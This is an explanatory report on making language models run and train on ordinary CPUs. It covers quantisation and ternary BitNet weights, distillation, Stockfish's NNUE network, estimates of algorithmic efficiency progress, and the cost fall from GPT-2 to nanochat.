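### Fewer bits per weight

Memory limits the speed of a single reply, so the simplest way to make a model faster on a CPU is to shrink its weights. Developers usually train with 16-bit numbers and can round the weights afterwards, which is called quantisation. One common format divides the weights into groups of 32. It stores each weight as one of 16 levels, which takes 4 bits, and gives each group a 16-bit scale for converting the levels back into ordinary numbers. The total is (32 × 4 + 16) ÷ 32 = 4.5 bits per weight. The free program llama.cpp, released in 2023, made such formats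 popular on laptops.

Rounding to about 4 bits reduces accuracy very little, but going much lower can reduce it severely. prism-ml's *Ternary-Bonsai-27B-gguf*, a company's notes on a compressed model it released in July 2026, compares versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B on 15 benchmarks. The 16-bit original, at 54 gigabytes, averaged 85.1. A "4-bit" version of 17.6 gigabytes averaged 85.0, and a "2-bit" version of 9.4 gigabytes averaged 72.7. With the "2-bit" version, the score on a test of general knowledge dropped only from 93 to 89, but the score on a mathematics competition that requires long reasoning dropped from 93 to 58. A user who tried a few simple questions might not notice the loss.

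Microsoft's BitNet models avoid some of this damage by learning with coarse weights from the start. *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024) introduced BitNet b1.58, in which every weight in the main layers is −1, 0 or +1. The name comes from log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58, the number of bits needed to record a choice among three values. During training, the software divides the weights in a matrix by their average size and rounds each result to the nearest of the three values. If the average size is 0.4, a weight of 0.7 becomes +1, 0.1 becomes 0 and −0.3 becomes −1. As in FlashLM, additions and subtractions then replace most of the multiplications.

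Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report*, trained a version of BitNet with 2 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens. It averaged 54.2 on their benchmarks, against 55.2 for the 16-bit Qwen2.5 1.5B, the best of the other small models they tested. Its main layers took 0.4 gigabytes, compared with Qwen's 2.6, and it needed 29 milliseconds per token on a laptop CPU, compared with Qwen's 65. Its advantage over ordinary quantisation is smaller. Qwen2.5 quantised to 4 bits takes 0.7 gigabytes, and it scores higher than BitNet on a broad test of knowledge (58 to 53) but lower on school mathematics (51 to 58).

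Storing the three values compactly is awkward because computers handle memory in whole bits. Wang and colleagues therefore stored the weights in groups of three. A group has 27 possible combinations, and each except three zeros has a mirror image with the signs reversed. Counting each mirrored pair as one pattern leaves 14 patterns, which fit in 4 bits. Another bit records the sign, so a group takes 5 bits, or 1.67 bits per weight. The program calculates the sum for every pattern in advance and then looks up the answer instead of multiplying. The table shows their measured speeds in tokens per second, with a dash where the model was too large for the machine.

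| Parameters | Intel laptop chip, 16 bits | Intel, 4.5 bits | Intel, 1.67 bits | M2 Ultra, 4.5 bits | M2 Ultra, 1.67 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 3.3 | 9.1 | 20.7 | 39.5 | 55.4 |
| 30 billion | – | 2.1 | 5.0 | 11.0 | 19.6 |
| 100 billion | – | 0.7 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 7.5 |

Microsoft advertises that its software can run a 100-billion-parameter BitNet model on one CPU at reading speed. The M2 Ultra can do that, but its memory is more than eight times as fast as the laptop's. The largest official BitNet model Microsoft lists has only 2.4 billion parameters, and the software includes a tool for creating dummy models in sizes that nobody has released. Ma and colleagues leave for future work whether ternary models (those with three-valued weights) perform as well as ordinary ones at 7 billion parameters and above. The compressed model from prism-ml, a ternary version of Qwen3.6-27B,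 is some evidence that they can. It takes up about 7 gigabytes and averages 80.5, which is 95% of the original's score.

Ternary weights make a model less demanding to run but not to train. Each training step changes a weight only slightly, usually too little to move it from 0 to 1, so the software has to keep a 16-bit master copy where small changes can build up. It rounds the weights for each forward pass but applies the changes to the unrounded copy. By the standard rule, training Ma and colleagues' model took about 5 × 10²² FLOP, more than training Fugaku-LLM did. The 128-core Xeon would take almost six years to do this much computation at the peak speed of its matrix engines. OpenBMB's *BitCPM-CANN-3B*, a later ternary model, was trained with a system built for Huawei's Ascend accelerators.

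### Small models taught by large ones

Another way to fit a capable model on a laptop is distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. The small model may learn from the probabilities the large one assigns to every possible next token, or simply from text the large one has written. Either gives it more guidance than ordinary text, which provides only the word that happened to come next.

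In May 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used reasoning written by its large R1 model to train an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. The small model scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, according to Epoch AI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models of October 2024, scored 60%. At 4 bits per weight, the small model's weights take up 4 gigabytes, the same as in the example above, so a laptop CPU can run it. But DeepSeek used accelerators both to train R1 and to generate the reasoning.

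### A chess network built for CPUs

Stockfish, the strongest chess program for most of the past decade, uses a neural network designed for CPUs. The design is called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". Yu Nasu invented it in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and Stockfish adopted it in 2020.

The chess program Stockfish examines millions of positions and must quickly estimate who is winning in each. It uses each estimate to decide which position to examine next, so it cannot easily collect a large batch for a GPU. Sending positions to a GPU one at a time would take longer than evaluating them on the CPU.

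Stockfish's first network had about 41,000 inputs for each player, one for every combination of that player's king position with another piece on a particular square. At most 30 of these can be active at once, because the board holds at most 30 pieces besides the kings. The first layer has 256 units per player, so calculating it in full for both would take 2 × 41,000 × 256, or about 21 million multiplications. Adding up only the weights of the active inputs takes at most 15,360 additions. An ordinary move changes two inputs per player, since a piece leaves one square and arrives on another. Stockfish keeps the previous totals, subtracts the weights for the old square and adds those for the new one, which takes 1,024 additions and subtractions. A king move changes all of that player's inputs, so Stockfish recalculates that player's totals in full. The remaining layers are small and need about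 17,000 multiplications of 8-bit numbers, which vector instructions perform dozens at a time.

NNUE therefore does less than a thousandth of the arithmetic of a dense calculation. Like SLIDE, it skips inactive units, but it identifies them exactly and so loses no accuracy. Although the network slowed the search, Stockfish became much stronger. Its developers reported that the first version with NNUE won ten times as many pairs of games against its predecessor as it lost.

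Stockfish's main rival, Leela Chess Zero, follows the design of Google DeepMind's AlphaZero and runs a much larger network on GPUs. Leela judges individual positions better, while Stockfish examines hundreds of times as many. Leela beat Stockfish in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2019 and early 2020. Stockfish regained the title in mid-2020, shortly before it adopted NNUE, a network that runs on CPUs. Using NNUE, it beat Leela by 54.5 to 45.5 that autumn to keep the title, then won every season through 2024. The organisers give each program its own type of hardware, so the matches were not played on equal budgets, but the results show that a CPU network can win at the highest level.

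Stockfish's developers still train its network on GPUs, using data from the Leela project, whose volunteers generated it largely on GPUs. Stockfish's method of reusing earlier totals is also hard to apply to language models. The key-value cache similarly saves these models from recalculating earlier tokens, but each new token still has to pass through all the active weights.

### How far consumer hardware lags behind the frontier

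In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming GPU costing less than $2,500, Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run open models as good as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models of any size had trailed the leading closed models by an average of only four months since January, but many of these open models are far too large for a home computer.

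The RTX 5090 is sold for games, but it has matrix engines and reads its memory at 1.8 terabytes a second. Epoch AI's estimate is therefore about a cheap accelerator and does not apply directly to CPUs. An ordinary PC with 32 gigabytes of memory can hold many of the same models, since a model with 30 billion parameters takes 17 gigabytes at 4.5 bits per parameter. But it would run them slowly, as the Intel laptop chip generated only 2 tokens a second with a model of that size.

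Mixture-of-experts models suit such a PC much better. Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. The PC has to store the whole model but reads only about 1.7 gigabytes of it per token. At 100 gigabytes a second, that raises the limit to about 60 tokens a second. In Epoch AI's data, the July 2025 version scored 53 on a combined index of AI ability, just above the 52 of OpenAI's o1 from December 2024, though it was slightly behind o1 on the other three measures. By that index, someone with no GPU who was willing to wait for answers could run a model about as good as the frontier of eight months earlier.

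People who can run a model on their own CPU might still prefer to pay for one in a data centre. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, so the paid service quickly gets cheaper. Running a model at home makes more sense for people who want privacy or have no reliable internet connection.

### Reasoning models and agents

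Slow generation has become a bigger problem because recent reasoning models produce much more text, working through a problem before they answer. A chain of 10,000 tokens would take nearly seven minutes at 25 tokens a second, and well over an hour at the 2 tokens a second that the 30-billion-parameter model reached on a laptop. Reading speed is no longer a sensible target when most of the text is intermediate working.

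Agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks, have to read a lot of input, and arithmetic, not memory, limits how fast they can read it. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report that agent workloads now dominate inference traffic. In one of its scenarios for agents, Epoch AI assumes 25,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output. For the 8-billion-parameter model, reading 25,000 tokens takes 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or 3.6 minutes at the speed that Chen and Chen measured on eight ordinary cores. An H100 at 40% utilisation would need about one second.

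Agents do not usually have to reprocess all their input at each step. In Quilici and colleagues' benchmark, over 95% of the input was already in the key-value cache. With 5% left to process, the CPU's delay would fall to 11 seconds. But the cache for 25,000 tokens takes up about 3.3 gigabytes, and reading it along with the weights would lower the laptop's limit from 25 tokens a second to 14.

These workloads depend on memory and fast connections between chips as well as arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. An export rule based on arithmetic speed, like the US thresholds of 2023, can therefore underestimate how useful a chip is for inference. Demand for tokens may be growing even faster, at roughly tenfold a year, according to Epoch AI's article on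 a possible shortage, though it calls its estimates highly uncertain.

AI agents also increase demand for CPUs. When an agent tests a program, searches a database or opens a web page, most of that work runs on CPUs, while the language model runs on accelerators. In *Demand for data center CPUs has surged, and AI agents are responsible*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that data-centre operators are paying closer attention to the ratio of CPUs to GPUs. They are buying these CPUs to work alongside GPUs, not to replace them.

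## How fast algorithms have cut the compute needed for a fixed result

Better algorithms have made small models good enough to run on a laptop, and they also reduce the computation needed to train a model of a given quality. For someone with only CPUs, that reduction determines how long it takes for a training job to become practical. Published estimates of the yearly reduction range from 1.7-fold to 60-fold, largely because researchers have measured different things.

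### AlexNet's accuracy with a forty-fourth of the arithmetic

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, counted the FLOP that later image networks needed to match AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 ImageNet competition. Their target was 79.1% "top-5" accuracy, which means that the correct label is among the network's five best guesses. They trained well-known designs from 2012 to 2019, mostly with the standard settings in PyTorch, and stopped counting when each one matched AlexNet. The computation is

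FLOP per image × images per epoch × number of epochs,

where an epoch is one pass through the training images. AlexNet took 90 epochs. EfficientNet, a Google design from 2019, took four, and each epoch needed half as much arithmetic. Together these savings come to a factor of 44 over seven years, or a halving about every 16 months. Moore's Law gives a factor of 11 over the same period.

AlexNet's original training took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A forty-fourth of that is about 10¹⁶ FLOP, which the 128-core Xeon of 2025 could do in 11 minutes at the peak speed of its vector instructions.

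The factor of 44 depends on some small choices. At fixed points, training software usually lowers the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the parameters. With the standard schedule, many networks matched AlexNet at exactly the 31st epoch, when the first reduction took effect. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule, which often raised the measured saving two- to fourfold but hardly changed the networks' final accuracy. The saving would have been 30-fold if AlexNet's inventors had stopped training after 62 epochs, when the network had almost finished improving.

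Hernandez and Brown found a similar halving time of 17 months for the computation needed to reach the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a network from 2015. Efficiency improved much faster in machine translation, where a transformer from 2017 matched a 2014 system with 61 times less computation.

The dollar cost of training a network can fall faster than the computation required. Entrants in the DawnBench competition cut the cost of training to ResNet-50's accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, while the computation needed to reach that accuracy fell only tenfold in four years. Hernandez and Brown attribute the difference to cheaper cloud services, better chips and higher utilisation. Software that keeps a GPU busier doesn't help someone training on a CPU, who does benefit when a network needs fewer operations.

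Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated a faster rate by analysing published results instead of retraining the networks. Using data on 124 vision models, they fitted an equation that predicts accuracy from the computation used, the number of training images and the year. If newer models are more accurate than older ones with the same computation and data, the equation attributes the difference to algorithms. They found that the computation needed for a given accuracy halves every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months, which includes Hernandez and Brown's 16 months.

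Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AlexNet's accuracy was too easy a target. Progress looks faster when the target is harder, because an old design that needs moderately more computation to reach an easy target might need an astronomical amount to reach a hard one. They estimate that the halving time is 7.7 months for networks whose first guess is right 60% of the time, and only 0.7 months for 88%. But AlexNet scores about 63% on this measure, so the choice of target cannot explain the whole difference between 16 months and nine. Another likely cause is that Hernandez and Brown trained a modern copy of AlexNet with a better way of setting the initial parameters than the original had, which makes later progress look smaller. Erdil and Besiroglu excluded such copies from their data.

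### The same measurement for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used a similar method on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured how well each model predicted the next token in standard collections of text from Wikipedia and newspapers. The error in these predictions, called the loss, falls as a model gets larger and trains on more text. The fitted equation is, in outline,

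L = A / (N′)^α + B / (D′)^β

where L is the loss and the constants A, B, α and β come from the data. N′ and D′ are the "effective" numbers of parameters and training tokens. They equal the real numbers N and D in a reference year and then grow as algorithms improve:

N′ = N × 2^(t/T_N) and D′ = D × 2^(t/T_D).

Here t is the time since the reference year, and T_N and T_D are the times better algorithms take to double the value of a parameter and of a token, respectively. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, the two gains multiply, so the doubling time T for "effective compute" is given by 1/T = 1/T_N + 1/T_D. For example, if parameters doubled in value every 24 months and tokens every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months.

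Ho and colleagues' best estimate was that the computation needed to reach the same loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The requirement therefore fell by a factor of about 2.7 each year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. Ho and colleagues also tried about 90 versions of the equation, and the ten that fitted best gave a median of 7.8 months but a wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6. The estimate is uncertain partly because researchers usually introduced new algorithms and larger training runs together, which makes their effects hard to measure individually. It also includes improvements in the quality of training text, which the equation does not separate from better use of the same text.

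Increases in computation mattered more than better algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in computation, while the actual computation used in large training runs rose about a million-fold. They also estimated that larger models and datasets accounted for 60–95% of the improvement from one well-known model to another, and algorithms for 5–40%, averaging over the different orders in which the changes could have happened.

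The 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation, since no pair of models in the dataset shows such a large saving. Epoch AI, whose researchers led the study, cautions against applying the trend to small training budgets, because some innovations help only large models. This caution applies to CPU users, whose budgets are small. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that the total gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP may be only about 20-fold.

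A more recent study, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), does observe large savings directly. It covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among major developers, the smallest amount of computation that gave a score of 15%, corrected for lucky guesses, on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold, from about 1.3 × 10²³ to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. At the peak speed of its matrix engines, the 128-core Xeon would take 15 years to do the larger computation and less than four months to do the smaller.

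Techniques that spread across the whole industry explain only part of this fall in compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate that these techniques improved efficiency 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly three- to fourfold a year. The rest came from differences between companies and between individual models. Some of the fall may also reflect distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, since researchers usually don't count the compute used to train the larger model.

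### From threefold to sixtyfold a year

*The Price of Progress* estimates efficiency gains for running models, not training them. It tracks the cost of reaching a given benchmark score from April 2024 to October 2025, calculated as the number of tokens each model used multiplied by the price per token. To isolate algorithmic gains, the researchers looked at open models, because any company can offer them and competition should keep prices close to costs. They then removed the effect of cheaper hardware, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts at about 1.3-fold a year. The remaining gain was about threefold a year. The total price fell much faster for high scores than for low ones, at 31-fold a year in the top band of a science benchmark and 1.7-fold in the bottom band.

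Developers can reduce the compute a model needs for inference by making it smaller and training it for longer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that a tenfold saving in inference compute this way takes 10 to 100 times more training compute. This trade-off helps people who only want to run a model on a CPU, but not those who want to train one there.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate of progress was "maybe ~4x/year". *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, points out that this guess gives a halving time of six months, compared with eight months for Ho and colleagues' result and seven and a half for *The Price of Progress*. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Ho and colleagues' figure describes training on text, *The Price of Progress* describes the price of answers,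 and Amodei's figure is an informal guess.

Estimates that include recent models are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability and found that the training compute for a given ability fell about sixfold a year. This figure depends on how much ability rises with compute when the algorithm stays the same, which they estimated from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The first two generations give a rate of four- or fivefold a year and the third gives 20-fold, so the result depends heavily on a dozen models from one company.

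The highest prominent estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. "Catch-up" progress is the fall in the compute needed to repeat something that another model has already done. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the study drew a line through the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any before them. The median line fell 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the better-documented scores fell 57-fold a year, which the title rounds up to 60.

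Leaving out Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 lowers the average only from 57-fold to 44-fold and leaves the median at 16-fold. A critic had argued that these two inefficient models drove the result, because their developers had used enormous amounts of computation to make up for weaker algorithms, so the next model to match them seemed like a breakthrough. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, matched Grok 3's score band about a week later with much less computation, but algorithms did not improve that much in a week. The critic later accepted that the objection was wrong as stated.

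The critic's other objections are stronger. The rates for individual scores range from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, so the average depends heavily on how the scores are weighted. Developers have also increasingly trained models for the kinds of task in benchmarks. And reasoning models need less training for a given score partly because they do more computation when they answer. Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B did better than Qwen2.5 72B, which is seven and a half months older, with about a tenth of the training compute. That corresponds to a 40-fold reduction a year. But Qwen3 30B-A3B costs more to use, especially on a slow CPU, because it writes far more tokens per answer.

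MIRI's overall estimate, 20-fold a year with an 80% interval of 2 to 200, is lower than its headline figure. The critic forecast a fall of about 13-fold over the next year for one particular model. By then they disagreed mainly about how to interpret the measurement.

Anson Ho, a lead author of both the 2024 study and the *Rosetta Stone* paper, reviewed these estimates in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess was that the compute needed for a fixed result falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Unlike the 2024 figure, this includes post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason. He thinks much of the progress comes from better data, not better algorithms. He also accepts a criticism that the 2024 study wrongly treated all laboratories as equally efficient at any given time, which could have made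 its growth rate as much as nine times too high. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a more cautious range of two- to sixfold a year.

| Estimate | What fell | Annual reduction | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training FLOP to match AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | 16 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training compute for a given ImageNet accuracy | 2.5× | 9 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Compute to predict text equally well, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 8.4 |
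| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running a model at a given score, without hardware gains | 3× | 7.5 |
| Amodei | Informal guess | 4× | 6 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training compute for a given combined benchmark ability | 6× | 4.6 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Best guess for all training, including post-training | 10× | 3.6 |
| MIRI, median | Least training compute to repeat a benchmark score | 16× | 3 |
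| MIRI, weighted average | The same | 57× | 2 |

The lower figures in the table come mostly from simple, stable measures, such as image accuracy or text prediction. The higher ones come from recent benchmarks and include more ways of improving a model. The faster catch-up rates are more relevant to a CPU user who wants a chatbot as good as last year's, if larger models are available to learn from. For training from scratch, eight months is a reasonable, cautious estimate.

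### Less computation and less data

An algorithm can also be efficient with data, which means it learns from fewer examples. This is easy to confuse with saving computation. Hernandez and Brown describe EfficientNet's reduction from 90 epochs to four as data efficiency, but EfficientNet trained on the same 1.28 million images as the network it was compared with and made fewer passes through them. Erdil and Besiroglu counted the images themselves and found no clear improvement. They estimated that images became 38% more valuable each year, but the confidence interval ran from a loss of 47% to a gain of 134%.

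When a language model is trained on each token once, data efficiency and compute efficiency are closely linked. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A method that needs half as many tokens for a model of the same size therefore needs about half the compute, unless it does more computation per token.

EfficientZero, which Weirui Ye and colleagues introduced in 2021, learned to play Atari video games from about two hours of play per game. Its average score across 26 games was nearly twice that of a human tester. DeepMind's earlier program DQN needed about 500 times as much play for similar results. But EfficientZero does more computation for each hour of play, so it did not reduce computation by the same factor. It learns to predict how the game will develop, simulates dozens of possible continuations before choosing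 a move, and repeatedly re-analyses old moves with its latest network.

This exchange is excellent for a robot that has to learn in real time, since an hour of experience takes an hour to collect. It is less attractive to someone training a game-playing program on a CPU, which can easily generate more play but has little capacity for large networks. According to a 2021 study that Ho and colleagues cite, data efficiency in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method EfficientZero uses, has doubled every 5 to 18 months, but that rate cannot be used to predict when CPUs will become sufficient.

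### How long a CPU user has to wait

Suppose that a job costs G times as much on CPUs as on accelerators, and that better algorithms halve the necessary computation every H months. After t months, the job on CPUs costs

G × 2^(−t/H)

times what it originally cost on accelerators. The CPU user pays the original accelerator price when this equals 1, which happens when 2^(t/H) = G. Taking logarithms gives

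t = H × log₂(G).

To close a 20-fold gap, the computation has to halve about 4.3 times (log₂ 20), which takes about 35 months at eight months per halving. The table gives the wait in years. It also includes a threefold gap, roughly the difference in peak speed per dollar between the 2025 Xeon with its matrix engines and Nvidia's B200. The 3.6-month halving time in the table corresponds to Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold reduction a year.

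| Hardware gap | H = 3.6 months | H = 8 months | H = 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 6.6 | 13.3 |

The wait grows with the logarithm of the gap, so a gap of 1,000 takes only 2.3 times as long to offset as a gap of 20. The halving time has a much stronger effect, since doubling it doubles the wait. Ho and colleagues' confidence interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which puts the wait for a gap of 20 between 1.6 and 5.2 years. Uncertainty about the speed of algorithmic progress therefore matters more than the long-disputed question of whether GPUs are 10 or 20 times better than CPUs.

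CPUs also become cheaper. If the price of an operation on a CPU halves every 24 months and algorithms halve the number of operations every eight months, the cost of the job halves every six months, because the two rates add (1/8 + 1/24 = 1/6). The wait then falls to 2.2 years for a 20-fold gap and five years for a 1,000-fold gap.

This delay is the relevant measure for policies that aim to keep a particular capability out of reach. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that if algorithms keep improving, developers could eventually train dangerous models on small, unmonitored clusters. It adds that limits on computing would probably become unworkable if one consumer GPU were enough to train such models. The formula implies that ordinary CPUs would be enough at most a few years later, for the hardware gaps and halving times that seem most plausible.

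### Why the gap at the frontier stays

The formula compares a future CPU user with a present accelerator user, but accelerator users can use the better algorithms too. After t months, a job costs 2^(−t/H) of its original accelerator price on accelerators and G × 2^(−t/H) of that price on CPUs, so the ratio is still G. For example, if a job costs $1 million on accelerators and $20 million on CPUs, then 35 months later it costs $50,000 on accelerators and $1 million on CPUs. The accelerator user could instead spend $1 million on a job 20 times as large.

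A larger training run usually gives a better model. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the performance of the best models to training compute. Between the first and last periods in their data, the training compute of the top model rose nearly 5,000-fold, compared with a 7.5-fold gain from shared techniques. A developer who adopted those techniques without using more compute would have fallen far behind.

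How far behind depends on whether the CPU user's spending keeps up. If algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year and the leaders' computation grows 4.4-fold, their effective compute grows about 12-fold a year. A CPU user who always spent as much as the leaders would trail by 1.2 years with a gap of 20 and 2.7 years with a gap of 1,000. Few could do so, because the leaders' spending is already enormous. If the CPU user's computation stayed constant, only the algorithms would improve, and the lag would grow by about seven months every year. (These figures assume that better algorithms help small and large training runs equally.)

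The gap between CPUs and accelerators shrinks only when something helps CPUs more. New hardware can do this, as Intel's matrix engines did, and so can algorithms that replace dense arithmetic with irregular steps, as SLIDE and NNUE do.

Most algorithm designers have instead favoured methods that suit accelerators. Hernandez and Brown attribute at least a factor of four in their 44-fold gain to sparsity, meaning fewer connections between units. But they quote the designers of GoogLeNet, an influential network from 2014, who wanted the benefits of sparsity in a form that existing hardware could still calculate with dense matrices. Techniques that depend on 4-bit arithmetic or very large batches widen the gap between accelerators and CPUs, because accelerators handle both better. Accelerators may also be necessary for discovering new algorithms, in which case CPU users would depend on accelerator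 owners for the progress that eventually helps them.

Algorithmic progress can still narrow the gap between CPUs and accelerators for a particular result by reducing the number of machines the job needs. Google's 2012 CPU cluster wasted most of its capacity when it split a network over 81 machines. A better algorithm that let one CPU server do the same job would eliminate that loss. An accelerator owner who already used a single server would gain nothing comparable. CPU users therefore probably benefit most when reproducing old results that now fit on one machine.

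## From GPT-2 in 2019 to nanochat in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-2 in February 2019. It had trained the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 32 Google TPUs for a week. In January 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, matched GPT-2's test results using nanochat, a small open-source training program, which ran for three hours on one server with eight H100 GPUs.

### What the two runs cost

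In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy (2026) calculates the cost of training GPT-2 as 32 TPUs × 168 hours × $8 an hour, or about $43,000. Karpathy reconstructed this from a 2019 Reddit thread and an online description of the model. Karpathy calls the TPUs "chips", but according to *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026), $8 an hour was Google's price for a TPU v3 device, a board with four chips. If OpenAI used 32 single chips, the cost was about $11,000. But by the estimates of GPT-2's training computation below, single chips would have had to run at 44–94% of their peak speed all week, so boards are more likely.

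The nanochat run took 3.04 hours. At $24 an hour for the server, it cost $73, about 1/600 of the cost of training GPT-2. Its target was GPT-2's score of 0.2565 on CORE, which combines 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. nanochat's *Leaderboard* records four faster runs by 9 March 2026, and Apidog, a software company, lists a sixth run that took 1.65 hours.

| Run | Hours | Cost at $24 an hour | Main change |
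|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (29 January 2026) | 3.04 | $73 | – |
| 2 | 2.91 | $70 | 8-bit arithmetic |
| 3 | 2.76 | $66 | Larger batches |
| 4 | 2.02 | $48 | Different training text |
| 5 (9 March 2026) | 1.80 | $43 | Adjustments found by an AI agent |
| 6 | 1.65 | $40 | More such adjustments |

By the fifth run, the cost had fallen a thousandfold since 2019. The scores are noisy, though. Karpathy repeated the fourth run seven times and got scores from 0.251 to 0.268. Three were below GPT-2's score, and the average was just above it.

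### Where the 600-fold fall came from

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold fall might be the product of four factors: cheaper hardware (6×), better learning algorithms (5×), optimisations for particular hardware (2.5×) and better data (8×). He offers this breakdown as a plausibility check and says he did not examine the details. Only the figure for cheaper hardware comes from a measured trend, Epoch AI's estimate that computation per dollar rises 30% a year, which gives about sixfold over seven years.

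The two runs support that factor. A TPU v3 board had a peak speed of 420 trillion FLOP/s and cost $8 an hour. An H100 has a peak of 990 trillion and costs $3 an hour, so a dollar buys 6.3 times as much peak computation. Gundlach gets a factor of 11 from slightly different prices, but uses a peak of 1,979 trillion for the H100. Nvidia quotes that speed for matrices in which half the entries are zero in a regular pattern, which ordinary training does not use.

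The remaining factor of about 94 arises because nanochat needed fewer FLOP and its chips spent more of their time on useful arithmetic. According to the leaderboard, nanochat used 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in 10,949 seconds, which is 50% of the eight H100s' peak rate.

GPT-2's total is less certain because OpenAI did not say how many times the model went through its training text. Epoch AI estimates that the text contained about 10.7 billion tokens and considers 12 passes the most credible number, which gives

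6 × 1.5 × 10⁹ × 12 × 10.7 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.15 × 10²¹ FLOP.

That is 27 times nanochat's total and implies that the TPUs ran at 14% of their peak. The ratio would be 21 with Karpathy's figure of 100 billion tokens and 44 with Epoch AI's average estimate of 20 passes. The corresponding gains in utilisation would be 4.5-fold and 2.1-fold.

Byrnes's factors for algorithms and data multiply to 40, near the top of this range, and his factor of 2.5 for optimisation is near the bottom of its range. His breakdown therefore fits the evidence reasonably well, especially if GPT-2 was trained for about 20 passes.

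Any split of the saving between algorithms and data is still largely a guess. nanochat processed 8.8 billion tokens, about a fifteenth as many as GPT-2 would have in 12 passes over its training data. It also has only about 730 million parameters outside its embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers), roughly half of GPT-2's size.

Several changes to the algorithm contributed. nanochat adjusts most of its parameters with Muon, a newer method for turning errors into parameter changes. In three of every four layers, attention covers at most the last 1,024 tokens instead of 2,048. Extra embeddings add about 150 million parameters but almost no arithmetic, because the program only looks up the relevant rows.

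Better text also helped. OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat's first run used FineWeb-Edu, a filtered collection of educational pages. Byrnes would be "shocked" if this did not play a major role, but he has no measurement to support the factor of 8. The leaderboard's fourth run is a more direct test. Karpathy switched to Nvidia's ClimbMix dataset, and training time fell by 27%. He had tried three other datasets without improvement, so good data is hard to identify in advance.

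Gundlach estimates that better text alone made training only two to four times more efficient over this period. He attributes more of the gain to how developers use the text, since training a model on the same pages a dozen times improves it less than training it on new ones. He also warns that educational pages may resemble the test questions and so raise the score more than they improve the model in general.

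The NanoGPT speedrun is a related contest in which the training text is fixed. Contestants race to train a model the size of GPT-2's smallest version, 124 million parameters, to a set prediction error on eight H100s. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that the record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026. Gundlach used these records to estimate that algorithms have improved 1.6-fold a year since 2019, or about 27-fold in seven years.

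That figure alone would explain nanochat's entire saving in FLOP, leaving nothing for better data, but it is probably too high for nanochat. Gundlach suspects that contestants have tuned their programs to the contest. Karpathy, who borrowed most of nanochat's improvements from the contest, found that some of the contest's improvements did not work on his larger model. Byrnes's factor of 5 for algorithms may be too low, but the total saving of 21- to 44-fold is better supported than any estimate of how much each cause contributed.

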